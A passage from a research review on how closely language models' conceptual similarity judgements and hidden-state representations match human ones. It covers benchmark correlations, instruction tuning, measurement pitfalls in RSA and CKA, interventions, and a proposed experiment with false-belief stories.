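$$r_{AB\cdot I} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AI}\,r_{BI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AI}^2)(1-r_{BI}^2)}},$$

where $A$ is alignment, $B$ the benchmark and $I$ IFEval. BigBenchHard and IFEval correlate at 0.44, so the numerator for BigBenchHard is 0.74 − 0.68 × 0.44, or about 0.44, and dividing by 0.66 gives 0.67. The figures are approximate because not every model has a score on every benchmark.

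Controlling for instruction following removes more than half of the correlation between alignment and Math, since models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at following instructions, but it leaves most of the correlation with BigBenchHard. Studdiford and colleagues suggest that alignment with people's similarity judgements requires both broad knowledge and the ability to use it as instructed. Consistent with this, BigBenchHard alone accounts for 55% of the variance in alignment, and BigBenchHard and IFEval together account for about 70%.

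Two further results count against treating alignment as another measure of ability. The researchers included GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI, to get an approximate upper bound on alignment. It has a reported BigBenchHard score of 90.9, but several open models with much lower scores aligned better with people. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it in text, cannot answer questions, yet its vectors aligned notably well with the human map.

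FastText could score well without reasoning because which words occur together reflects much of how people group everyday objects, such as animals with animals and tools with tools. It also had an advantage over the language models because the researchers could use its vectors directly instead of asking it to choose.

### MuSR and belief tracking

The low figure for MuSR looks relevant to theory of mind because some of its questions are about false beliefs. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes 756 problems based on stories that are often hundreds of words long. In 256 of them, characters move objects, and the reader has to say where one of them would look for an object. The story implies, but doesn't state, who saw each move. For instance, a barista busy with a customer's latte art doesn't notice the manager moving something from the fridge to the storage room.

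The other 500 problems contain no questions about what someone believes. Half are murder mysteries, in which the reader works out which of two suspects had the means, a motive and an opportunity. The rest require the reader to find the best way to divide three people between two jobs. An overall MuSR score therefore mostly measures other things, and its correlation with alignment is weak evidence about belief tracking.

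Even the belief questions may not have measured belief tracking in the open models of 2023. A rule that always names the location mentioned most often in the story gets 35.9% of them right, compared with 24.6% for guessing. Four of the five open models that Sprague and colleagues tested did worse than that rule. Llama-2-70B scored 42.2% and GPT-4 scored 60.9%, while the majority vote of three human annotators scored 95%.

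Scores this close together could alone explain a low correlation. With 756 questions, each model's score has a standard error of nearly 2 points. If the scores of the 77 models had a standard deviation of only 2 points, most of the differences between them would be luck, and a true correlation of 0.74 would shrink to about 0.36. The five open models in the original study had a standard deviation of almost 4 points, which would reduce the correlation only to about 0.66. Studdiford and colleagues tested different models, so a narrow range of scores is a plausible but unproven explanation.

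MuSR also correlates weakly with most of the other benchmarks, at 0.03 with IFEval, 0.19 with Math and no more than 0.50 with any of them, so its low correlation is not specific to alignment. With IFEval held constant, MuSR predicts alignment better than Math or GPQA does. It would be more useful to correlate alignment with accuracy on the 256 belief questions alone, in models that clearly beat the most-mentioned-location rule.

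### Instruction tuning and size

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. Studdiford and colleagues put all the model properties into one regression and found that instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of alignment, adding an estimated 0.13 to R². The estimate rose to 0.24 when they repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

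Larger models were better aligned on the whole, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and R². But size had no significant effect in the regression, where the width of a model's layers and the length of text it can take in mattered more. Google's Gemma 3 models illustrate how this can happen:

| Gemma 3 model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 0.09 | 0.09 |
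| 4 billion | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 12 billion | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 27 billion | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Instruction tuning did not raise the smallest model's score, but it roughly tripled the scores of the others. Increasing size from 4 to 27 billion parameters made almost no difference. The pattern is different in other families. In FLAN-T5, an older instruction-tuned family from Google, R² rises steadily from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.30 in the largest.

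Modern models go through several stages of training after they have learned to predict text, and a few developers publish a copy from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the three such models called OLMo 7B, OLMo 13B and Instella 3B, both stages raised alignment, from an average of 0.24 to 0.34 and then 0.38. (Studdiford and colleagues also list a Llama model, but the score they give for its base version is the one their ranking gives to Tulu 3, which has already been through these stages.)

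The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, is meant to improve accuracy on tasks such as mathematics. Alignment stayed at about 0.41 in OLMo 13B and fell from 0.36 to 0.24 in OLMo 7B. One drop in one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that training for correct answers also makes a model's groupings more human-like.

Alignment also varied by object. Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They also matched people better on concrete words and typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings. The photographs may explain the last result, since a picture of a bat shows which meaning of the word is intended.

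### Hidden states and prompted choices disagree

Studdiford and colleagues measured alignment only from models' answers. Linhardt and colleagues measured it from both answers and hidden states, for 32 models and 2,539 word triplets. Their score is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the human majority. An individual person matches the majority 82% of the time on average, and guessing matches it 50% of the time.

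By hidden states, even tiny models were close to the human figure. The best of the models without instruction tuning was OpenELM-450M, at 82%, and across all the models, more parameters brought neither consistently better nor consistently worse agreement. By prompted choices, agreement rose steeply with size. These are some of the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | From hidden states | From prompted choices | Invalid replies |
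|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3% |

Llama-3.2-1B shows the clearest gap between alignment and accuracy. Measured from its hidden states, it groups words about as well as a person does, but its answers when prompted look like guesses. The hidden-state figures come from each model's best layer, but with this many triplets, picking the best layer could add perhaps two points, which is too little to explain the thirty-point gap.

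Llama-3.2-1B gave valid replies 99% of the time but named the wrong word in half of them, so format errors don't explain its failure. A prompted similarity choice is itself a task. The model has to read three words and a question, compare two of the words with the third, and turn the result into an answer. Its hidden states for the separate words contain the information needed for the comparison, but the model seems unable to carry it out.

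This changes how to interpret the correlations with benchmarks, because BigBenchHard and MMLU also require a model to read a question and produce an answer. A general skill at doing so would raise both benchmark scores and prompted alignment, even if all the models organised their concepts identically. Holding IFEval constant controls for only part of that skill, because obeying a word limit is not the same as making a comparison. Studdiford and colleagues noticed that models without instruction tuning tended to have lower alignment than their BigBenchHard scores would suggest, as one would expect if these models had the knowledge but handled the similarity question badly.

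Three models appear in both studies before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Agreement from hidden states (Linhardt and colleagues) | R² from prompted choices (Studdiford and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.10 → 0.46 |

Neither the two scales nor the words are comparable. But in the Gemma models, the hidden states were already close to human judgements before instruction tuning, so most of the large improvement in prompted choices probably reflects a better ability to answer. Qwen's hidden states improved a good deal, though some of that may come from the method. Linhardt and colleagues gave the untuned models each word alone and the tuned models the same word inside a chat format, where other tokens come before it.

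Linhardt and colleagues suggest that alignment in the hidden states may be a rough upper limit on alignment in the answers, but their appendix includes an exception. In two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek R1, the hidden states matched the majority on only 64% and 71% of triplets, yet the larger model's prompted choices matched it on 80%. The researchers suspect that a model that can reason at length depends less on having similarities in an easily readable form. The reasoning may not be the cause, because the models were also built on versions of Qwen trained for mathematics. Still, a reasoning model's answers can evidently be more human-like than a simple reading of its hidden states for single words.

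The flat line for hidden states may partly reflect how little the alignment scores vary. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models score between 77% and 82% on the triplets, and a range this narrow makes a strong correlation with any other measure hard to detect. Many of the triplets are very easy (is a waterwheel closer to a watermill or to "fingerlike"?), and people disagree with each other on the contested ones, so only the triplets in between can separate good models from very good ones.

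A model with a good overall score can also differ from people in a consistent way. Given "cat" and a choice between "rat" and "meow", most people chose "meow", but every model without instruction tuning chose "rat", as measured from its hidden states. The same models matched "dryer" with "dishwasher", while people matched it with "lint". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association and models more often by type, but they hand-picked these examples and did not test the idea on the full set.

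Human-level agreement on written words may not extend to people's judgements of pictures. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used hidden states from the much larger LLaMA3-70B to predict odd-one-out choices about the THINGS photographs. The predictions stayed below 67.7%, the ceiling set by how often people agree with each other. This ceiling isn't directly comparable to the 82% in the word study, which measures how often people agree with a majority vote rather than with another individual.

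### Commercial models

In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) asked GPT models to compare 67 common words in pairs, rating the similarity of each pair from 0 to 100. They correlated the models' distance matrices with one from human ratings and called the method "Turing RSA".

GPT-4's matrix correlated with the human one at 0.70, and GPT-3.5's at 0.46. Both models could easily reply with a number, so formatting errors cannot explain the gap. But the models differ in many ways, and comparing only these two cannot show which differences matter.

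To see how much individuals varied, the researchers also ran each model many times under different names, such as "Ms. Garcia" or "Dr. Kim", and treated each run as a participant. GPT-4's simulated participants agreed with one another more than real people did, even when the model was set to give varied responses. GPT-4 came closer to the average person but was worse at reproducing the differences between people.

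*A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to more models and to images. GPT-4o came closest to people, especially when given words. Models matched individual people moderately at best. This is partly expected, because one person's ratings contain noise that averaging removes, and the human average came from only eight people.

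Du and colleagues (2025) used triplets instead of ratings. According to Ramidi and Scharp's *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du's team analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 THINGS objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. They fitted a separate 66-dimensional map to the judgements of people and of each model. Many of the models' dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". The models' maps aligned strongly with the human map and with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces and to places.

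GPT-3.5 looks strongly aligned with people in one study and much less so in another. The studies used different versions of the model, different objects and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. An alignment score depends on how the model is questioned as well as on the model, so we can safely say one model is better aligned than another only when both have taken the same test.

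### What alignment predicts beyond accuracy

Alignment would be worth measuring even to people uninterested in human psychology if it predicted something that accuracy does not. It might do so for few-shot learning (picking up a new task from a handful of examples), generalisation to unfamiliar data, or robustness to inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

The idea that alignment is separate from accuracy comes largely from research on vision. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared image-recognition networks with people on the THINGS triplets, where the highest achievable accuracy was about 67%. According to Studdiford and colleagues, the training data and training objective strongly predicted how well a network matched people, while its architecture and size had little effect. Making a network more accurate did not reliably make its similarity judgements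 more like people's.

Studdiford and colleagues also cite studies from 2019 to 2024 for the claim that better-aligned models learn from fewer examples, generalise better, resist adversarial attacks and make more human-like errors. These findings may not hold for language models, and the direction of causation is often unclear. For example, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for learned representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019), one of the cited papers, treats robustness as shaping representations rather than resulting from them.

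Recent evidence on language models mostly concerns whether alignment is related to general ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) measured how closely language models' representations of captions matched the representations of the corresponding pictures in DINOv3, a vision model. Earlier work had reported that stronger language models match vision models better. The new study compared this alignment with scores on MMLU, the ARC Challenge (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It concludes that alignment is "not a universal proxy" for capability, and may be related mainly to abilities that depend on knowledge of the world.

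That agrees with the human comparison by Studdiford and colleagues, in which alignment's correlation with Math fell to 0.28 when IFEval was held constant, while its correlation with MMLU stayed at 0.58. The studies used different reference systems and measures, which gives their agreement some weight. The results also suggest that one reason alignment and benchmark scores go together is that both depend on knowledge. For example, a model has to know what a banjo is both to answer questions about it and to place it near a guitar.

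*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports that models did better on other tasks the more their representations resembled LLaMA3-70B's. This comparison measures similarity to a strong language model rather than to people, so a model could become more accurate and more like LLaMA3-70B without becoming more like people where LLaMA3-70B differs from them.

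None of these results establishes that alignment with people predicts anything that accuracy misses. Studdiford and colleagues and Linhardt and colleagues did not measure few-shot learning or robustness. A direct test would take many models and fit

$$\text{outcome} = \beta_0 + \beta_A\,\text{accuracy} + \beta_L\,\text{alignment} + \varepsilon,$$

where the outcome might be accuracy on altered problems. Alignment adds something if $\beta_L$ is reliably above zero.

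A positive $\beta_L$ can still be misleading, because benchmark accuracy is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose the outcome depends only on ability, a fifth of the variance in accuracy is noise, and alignment correlates with ability at 0.7. After controlling for accuracy, alignment will still have a partial correlation of about 0.4 with the outcome, even though it has no effect of its own, because it helps correct for the noise in the accuracy score. Models from the same family are also similar, so 77 models provide fewer than 77 independent observations.

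For belief stories, a researcher could measure accuracy on the usual versions, alignment on those same stories, and accuracy on altered versions with glass doors or a phone call. Using several tests of ability would reduce noise. The researcher should measure alignment from hidden states as well as prompted choices. A model that is bad at answering questions will do badly on both prompted similarity judgements and altered stories, so the two scores would correlate regardless of how the model groups the stories internally.

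## What a gap between accuracy and alignment can show

Suppose a model answers every question about a set of belief stories correctly and still groups the stories differently from people. Das and colleagues infer from results of this kind that a fundamental gap separates human and AI cognition. Their inference needs three further claims:

- people group these stories by belief
- the measured distances reflect how the model organises the stories, rather than how the researcher took the measurements
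- systems that organise the stories differently also work out their answers differently

All three are open to doubt, and nobody seems to have tested the first.

### How people group things depends on the question

In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026) gave six groups of about 100 students triplets drawn from 190 everyday objects. Two groups picked the two objects that looked most alike, two picked the pair with the most similar use, and two picked the pair they would most likely find together. For each question, one group saw photographs and the other read words. The answers differ a good deal between questions. For example, a chick goes with a parrot by kind but with a tractor by location, since chicks and tractors both belong on a farm.

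The researchers made a distance matrix for each group, using the counting method from the four-story example. The matrices clustered by instruction, with the photograph and word versions of each instruction close together, so changing the instruction affected the matrices more than replacing pictures with words. But the students saw worked examples and got feedback on practice trials, and the researchers dropped 67 of the 695 for failing attention checks. The study shows that people can regroup objects on request, but not which grouping they would choose by themselves.

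Language models also respond to such instructions, though less like people. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used 46 round objects, 25 artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables, with similar ranges of size in both groups. People judged the objects' similarity by size or by kind. Three models with 9 to 27 billion parameters did the same, and also answered a neutral question that mentioned neither size nor kind.

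| Instruction to the model | Compared with people judging kind | Compared with people judging size |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Judge by kind | 0.76 to 0.82 | – |
| Judge by size | – | 0.34 to 0.63 |

The figures are correlations between the models' maps and the human maps. With the best methods, the models' choices were about as accurate as people's, but alignment on size stayed weak. Das and colleagues report the same kind of gap, although the task here does not involve reasoning about minds.

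A model could be accurate but poorly aligned because it follows the instruction more strictly than people do. When people judge size, they may still keep fruit slightly apart from tools, so their map would partly reflect kind. A model that attends only to size would then match their map poorly. The published correlations cannot confirm or exclude this. People were also not tested in a neutral condition, so they may ordinarily have the same preference for kind as the models.

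Researchers disagree about what should make two stories similar. Hatzel and colleagues told the annotators in their competition to ignore the concrete setting. In *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024), the annotators agreed on nearly the opposite rule, under which a story about yelling at a friend at home and one about yelling at a friend in a restaurant are dissimilar because the place outweighs the shared action. Annotators for *Social Story Frames* (2025) compared what the author intended and how readers would judge the characters. All three rules are reasonable, and *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) treats similarity as a judgement with no single correct outcome.

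Readers who don't know the psychologist's category "false belief" may care more about whether Maxi gets his chocolate. No published study appears to have asked people to sort false-belief, irony and faux pas stories without telling them what to look for. *People represent their own mental states more distinctly than those of others* reports the closest human data, which concern mental states by themselves. Participants rated pairs of mental states as slightly less similar in their own minds than in other people's. The effect accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in the ratings, but it suggests that human similarity judgments can depend on whose mind the reader is considering.

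### People can show the same gap

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), people read a large set of stories. Later they read new stories and wrote out any originals that came to mind. Some new stories shared objects and events with an original but had a different causal structure, while others had the same causal structure but different objects.

Surface similarity had the most influence on which original stories people remembered. But when they saw both stories together and rated how well inferences from one would hold for the other, they relied on causal structure. In a further experiment, they could use that structure to tell possible matches apart in a recognition test, so they had not simply failed to take it in.

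By analogy, the story in which Maxi watches his mother would remind people of the story in which he is absent more readily than the story of the absent accountant would, even though the accountant's story supports the same inferences as the one about the absent Maxi. If we applied Das and colleagues' inference to these participants, we would have to conclude that people lack human-like understanding.

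The parallel is limited because being reminded of a story differs from choosing between two stories on a page, and the participants' similarity ratings did not predict which stories reminded them of which. People might therefore group belief stories by belief in a triplet task. The experiment still suggests that comparing human triplet choices with a model's activation distances is unfair, because people can compare the stories deliberately, while activation distances are measured without the model comparing them.

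A hint can also help people use information that they have but don't use spontaneously. Gentner and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which about 10% of people solved a medical puzzle unaided. About 30% solved it after reading a military story with an analogous solution, and about 75% did once they heard that the story might help.

The brain data that Kim and colleagues analysed contain a similar gap. Other participants viewed the photographs in quick succession while doing an unrelated task. Similarity in appearance explained some of their brain activity from 108 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and similarity in use explained some from 160 to 184 milliseconds. Similarity in location explained almost nothing beyond these two. The viewers presumably knew that toothbrushes belong in bathrooms, but the recordings are only a rough measure of what the brain does during passive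 viewing.

### How a measurement can create or hide a gap

Averaging hidden states over tokens makes the result depend on the length of the story. Suppose a model's hidden states differ by 3 units between kitchen and office stories at every token, and by 12 units between false-belief and true-belief stories, but only at the last 20 tokens, after the object has moved. In a 60-token story, the averages differ by 3 units for setting and 12 × 20/60 = 4 units for belief, so the stories group by belief. If every story gets another 140 tokens describing the room, the belief difference falls to 12 × 20/200 = 1.2 units and the stories group by setting, even though false-belief and true-belief stories still differ by 12 units at the last 20 tokens.

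Using only the last token would avoid this dilution, but the choice of layer would then matter more because the final layers prepare the next word. If the stories stop just before naming the place where the owner looks, the next word might be "blue" for Maxi and "desk" for the accountant. This separates the representations of two false-belief stories and can create a gap between accuracy and alignment. If each story instead ends by asking whether the owner is mistaken, the next word is "yes" for both, which brings the representations together and can hide a gap.

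Shared wording can have the same effect, because matched stories share most of their words and false-belief stories share phrases such as "while he was away".

Any two systems can look alike when there are few stories and many dimensions. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that centred kernel alignment (CKA) rises towards its maximum under these conditions. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 40 random vectors with 4,096 independent dimensions have a CKA of about 0.99, because each vector in each set resembles itself and hardly any other. Real hidden states vary in far fewer directions, so the inflation would be smaller. Shuffling the stories' labels would reveal the inflation, since the shuffled scores would be nearly as high as the original.

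### Distances and computations

Even a perfect measurement of distances would not support the third claim. Braun and colleagues showed that models can give the same answers with very different distances between their representations. The two versions of the small model that stores setting and belief as two numbers are an example.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks leave networks less freedom in one respect, because on a hard enough task, if one network's activity linearly predicts another's, their individual units must also line up. This does not guarantee a high RSA score, even on hard tasks. The small model shows how the score can still be low, since its two versions match unit for unit and differ only in the size of the belief unit's response.

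High representational similarity is stronger evidence of functional similarity than low similarity is of functional difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives and tests this asymmetry. As the similarity of two representations approached 1, so did the probability that they were functionally similar (an accuracy ratio above 0.95). But representations with low similarity were often functionally similar too.

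That guarantee applies only to near-perfect scores on a suitable measure. In the earlier example, a reader who ignored belief had a CKA of 0.99 with a reader who noticed it. Two systems can also be functionally similar without sharing a method. A model could reproduce the human distances between 40 stories by detecting the words "does not see", while people worked out what each character knew.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

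Some researchers respond to this freedom by fitting the model to people. If the rows of $X$ are a model's vectors for a set of items, a matrix of adjustable weights $W$ changes their similarities to

$$S = XWW^\top X^\top.$$

The fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict people's choices, and the researcher tests the prediction on new items. In the small model, multiplying the belief number by 9 is one such reweighting, and it turns a model that groups by setting into one that groups by belief. A fitted score therefore measures whether a linear readout can recover the information, much as a probe does, and cannot measure the gap in grouping.

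Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the model with the best fitted score is at least the right one. With human data nobody knows the right answer, so they created data for which they did:

1. They fitted 20 image-recognition networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices about the THINGS photographs. They also adjusted the randomness of each network's choices until these were as inconsistent as people's.
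2. They picked one fitted network and had it generate artificial choices.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch and tested them on images left out of the fitting.
4. They checked whether the network that had generated the choices predicted them best.

They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network as the generator 30 times. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. With a few thousand triplets, the procedure found the right network less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a smaller experiment, it succeeded less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, still less than 80% of the time.

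The number of adjustable weights does not explain this. Some networks have more units and therefore more weights, but giving every network the same 500 dimensions did not help. The errors were also systematic: a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly scored best on choices that other networks had generated. Adding ten more networks lowered the success rate to about 70%. Even identifying the general type of training, such as learning from labelled images or from images with captions, worked only 73.7% of the time.

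Fitting made the networks look alike because it pulled all their distance matrices towards a human one. The networks whose matrices moved furthest were the hardest to recover, since other networks could predict their choices more easily. On the real human data, several fitted networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest. Without fitting, the networks predicted human choices less well but were easier to tell apart. Avitan and Golan describe this as a trade-off between predictive accuracy and the ability to identify the right model.

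The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks, and the study covers pictures rather than language. Its results are also too optimistic in one way, because the right model was always among the candidates, which isn't guaranteed in a comparison with people.

This problem affects the main language-model comparisons in the previous section less, because Linhardt and colleagues chose a layer but fitted no weights, and Procrustes analysis cannot strengthen one dimension relative to another. Fitting would be much riskier with belief stories. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, $W$ has almost 17 million entries. The hidden states for 40 stories are nearly always linearly independent, so some $W$ can exactly reproduce any possible set of distances between the stories. A fitted score would be informative only for stories in settings that were not used in the fitting.

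### What interventions add

Distances can still be informative. Lampinen and colleagues, who documented how strongly distances favour easy features, argue that the features distances reveal often play a causal role. In their example, a network that computed an easy and a hard feature resembled one that computed only the easy feature because the two networks shared part of their computation. Biases in a representation can also influence what a system learns next. A model that separates stories mainly by setting might therefore learn a new rule about settings faster than one about beliefs, even if it answers questions about both perfectly.

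Under one definition, a pattern of activity is a representation only if a researcher can read information from it and change behaviour by altering it. Distances between patterns do not meet either condition on their own.

An interchange intervention, like the swaps between restaurant stories, tests the second condition. It replaces part of the hidden state for one story with the corresponding part from another:

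$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{target}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}),$$

where $P$ keeps only the directions that carry the feature of interest. In the small model, the state for the kitchen story with a false belief is (3, 1), and the state for the office story with a true belief is (−3, −1). Moving only the belief part from the second into the first gives (3, −1), the state for the kitchen story with a true belief. The model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. In the rescaled version the result is (3, −9), and the answer changes in the same way. The intervention finds the computation that the two versions share, whereas their distances suggest that they have little in common.

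*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends this to pairs of networks. The method learns a rotation and a scale for each network so that a chosen part of one network's activity can replace the matching part of the other's. If the second network then behaves as the transferred information predicts, both networks use that information in interchangeable forms. The two versions of the small model should pass this test, because their belief numbers differ only in scale. Grant applied the method to small networks trained on counting tasks, such as producing as many responses as there were symbols in the input. Recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, could encode numbers differently depending on the task.

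Interventions can also miss part of how a model works. A researcher chooses which directions to change, usually with the same analyses that favour strong, easy features, and may never test the others. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute, making one of several mechanisms look like the only one. Swapping in values from real stories, as the formula does, is gentler than adding a large multiple of a belief direction, but it can still miss a second mechanism.

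### A test that would answer the objections

A better test starts with stories in which belief and surface features vary independently. *Neuroanatomical correlates of forgiving unintentional harms* offers a precedent from research on moral judgement. It uses 36 scenarios, each with four versions that share the same background and combine a neutral or harmful belief with a neutral or harmful outcome.

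Ten settings would be enough for the Maxi stories. Each setting would have four versions, in which the owner has a true or false belief about where the object is, and the object ends up intact or ruined. This gives 40 stories in which neither the setting nor the outcome predicts the owner's belief. The wording for leaving and staying should vary, and all the stories should have the same length and closing sentence.

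Asking about random triplets would waste most of the effort. Forty stories allow 29,640 anchored questions, but only 360 of them directly oppose belief and setting, with one option sharing the anchor's belief but not its setting, the other sharing its setting but not its belief, and all three stories having the same outcome. Another 360 can oppose belief and outcome if both options come from one setting and the anchor from another. Avitan and Golan likewise recommend choosing items on which the candidate models disagree.

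Two separate groups of people would answer these 720 questions under different instructions. One group would choose the story that is more like the anchor, and the other would compare what the characters believe. Neither group should answer comprehension questions first, since a question about where Maxi will look would draw attention to his belief. If each person answered 40 questions, each group would need 180 people to get ten answers to every question.

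The researcher should keep all ten answers instead of only the majority choice. Huang and Usbeck argue in *Collapsing Distance* that majority labels reduce several legitimate readings of a story to one, so a model with an almost perfect score may have learned only the dominant reading. Every story should also serve as the anchor. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances must obey, such as the rule that A is as far from B as B is from A. A distance matrix built from only one direction could not reveal a violation of that rule.

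The model would answer the same questions under both instructions, with the options in both orders. The researcher would then compute distances between the model's activations, with the instruction placed before the story so that it can affect the story's hidden states. The researcher would use five settings to choose the layer and find the belief component, and the other five for the test. Agreement between random halves of each human group would give a noise ceiling for each instruction.

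The last step is to swap the belief component between stories. A successful swap changes the model's answer about where the owner will look but not its answer about where the object is. It may also change which stories the model chooses as similar, which would connect the belief to how the model groups stories. The table is for a model that answers the belief questions correctly before any swap. This includes questions about altered stories, except in rows that mention those stories.

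| Grouping | Effect of swapping the belief component | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| With neutral instructions, people and the model both group by setting or outcome | Any | The model differs from the researcher's labels, not from people |
| People group by belief without a prompt, and the model does so only on request | Changes answers and requested groupings | The model has a different default but can compare beliefs |
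| The model's choices follow belief, but its activation distances follow setting | Changes answers and choices | Belief has little weight in the distances, but the model uses it |
| People follow the belief instruction, but the model's choices do not | Changes answers only | The model uses beliefs to answer questions but not to compare stories |
| The model's activation distances follow belief | Changes neither answers nor choices | The distances may reflect a cue that accompanies belief, or the swap missed the component that matters |
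| Neither choices nor activation distances follow belief under either instruction | No component that changes the answers can be found | A shortcut is likely if the model also fails on altered stories |
| Choices and activation distances match people under both instructions | Changes answers and choices | The model groups these stories much as people do, though perhaps by other steps |
| The two halves of a human group disagree | Any | There is no stable human grouping to compare with the model |

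The strongest support for Das and colleagues' broad conclusion would be a model that does not use belief even when prompted to and has no belief component that affects its answers. Failing to find such a component is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model might store beliefs in a form that the search cannot detect. For commercial models with private hidden states, outside researchers could run only the part of the test that uses prompted choices. They could then establish whether a model differs from people by default or even when prompted to use belief, but not whether its answers come from a belief with low weight or from a shortcut.
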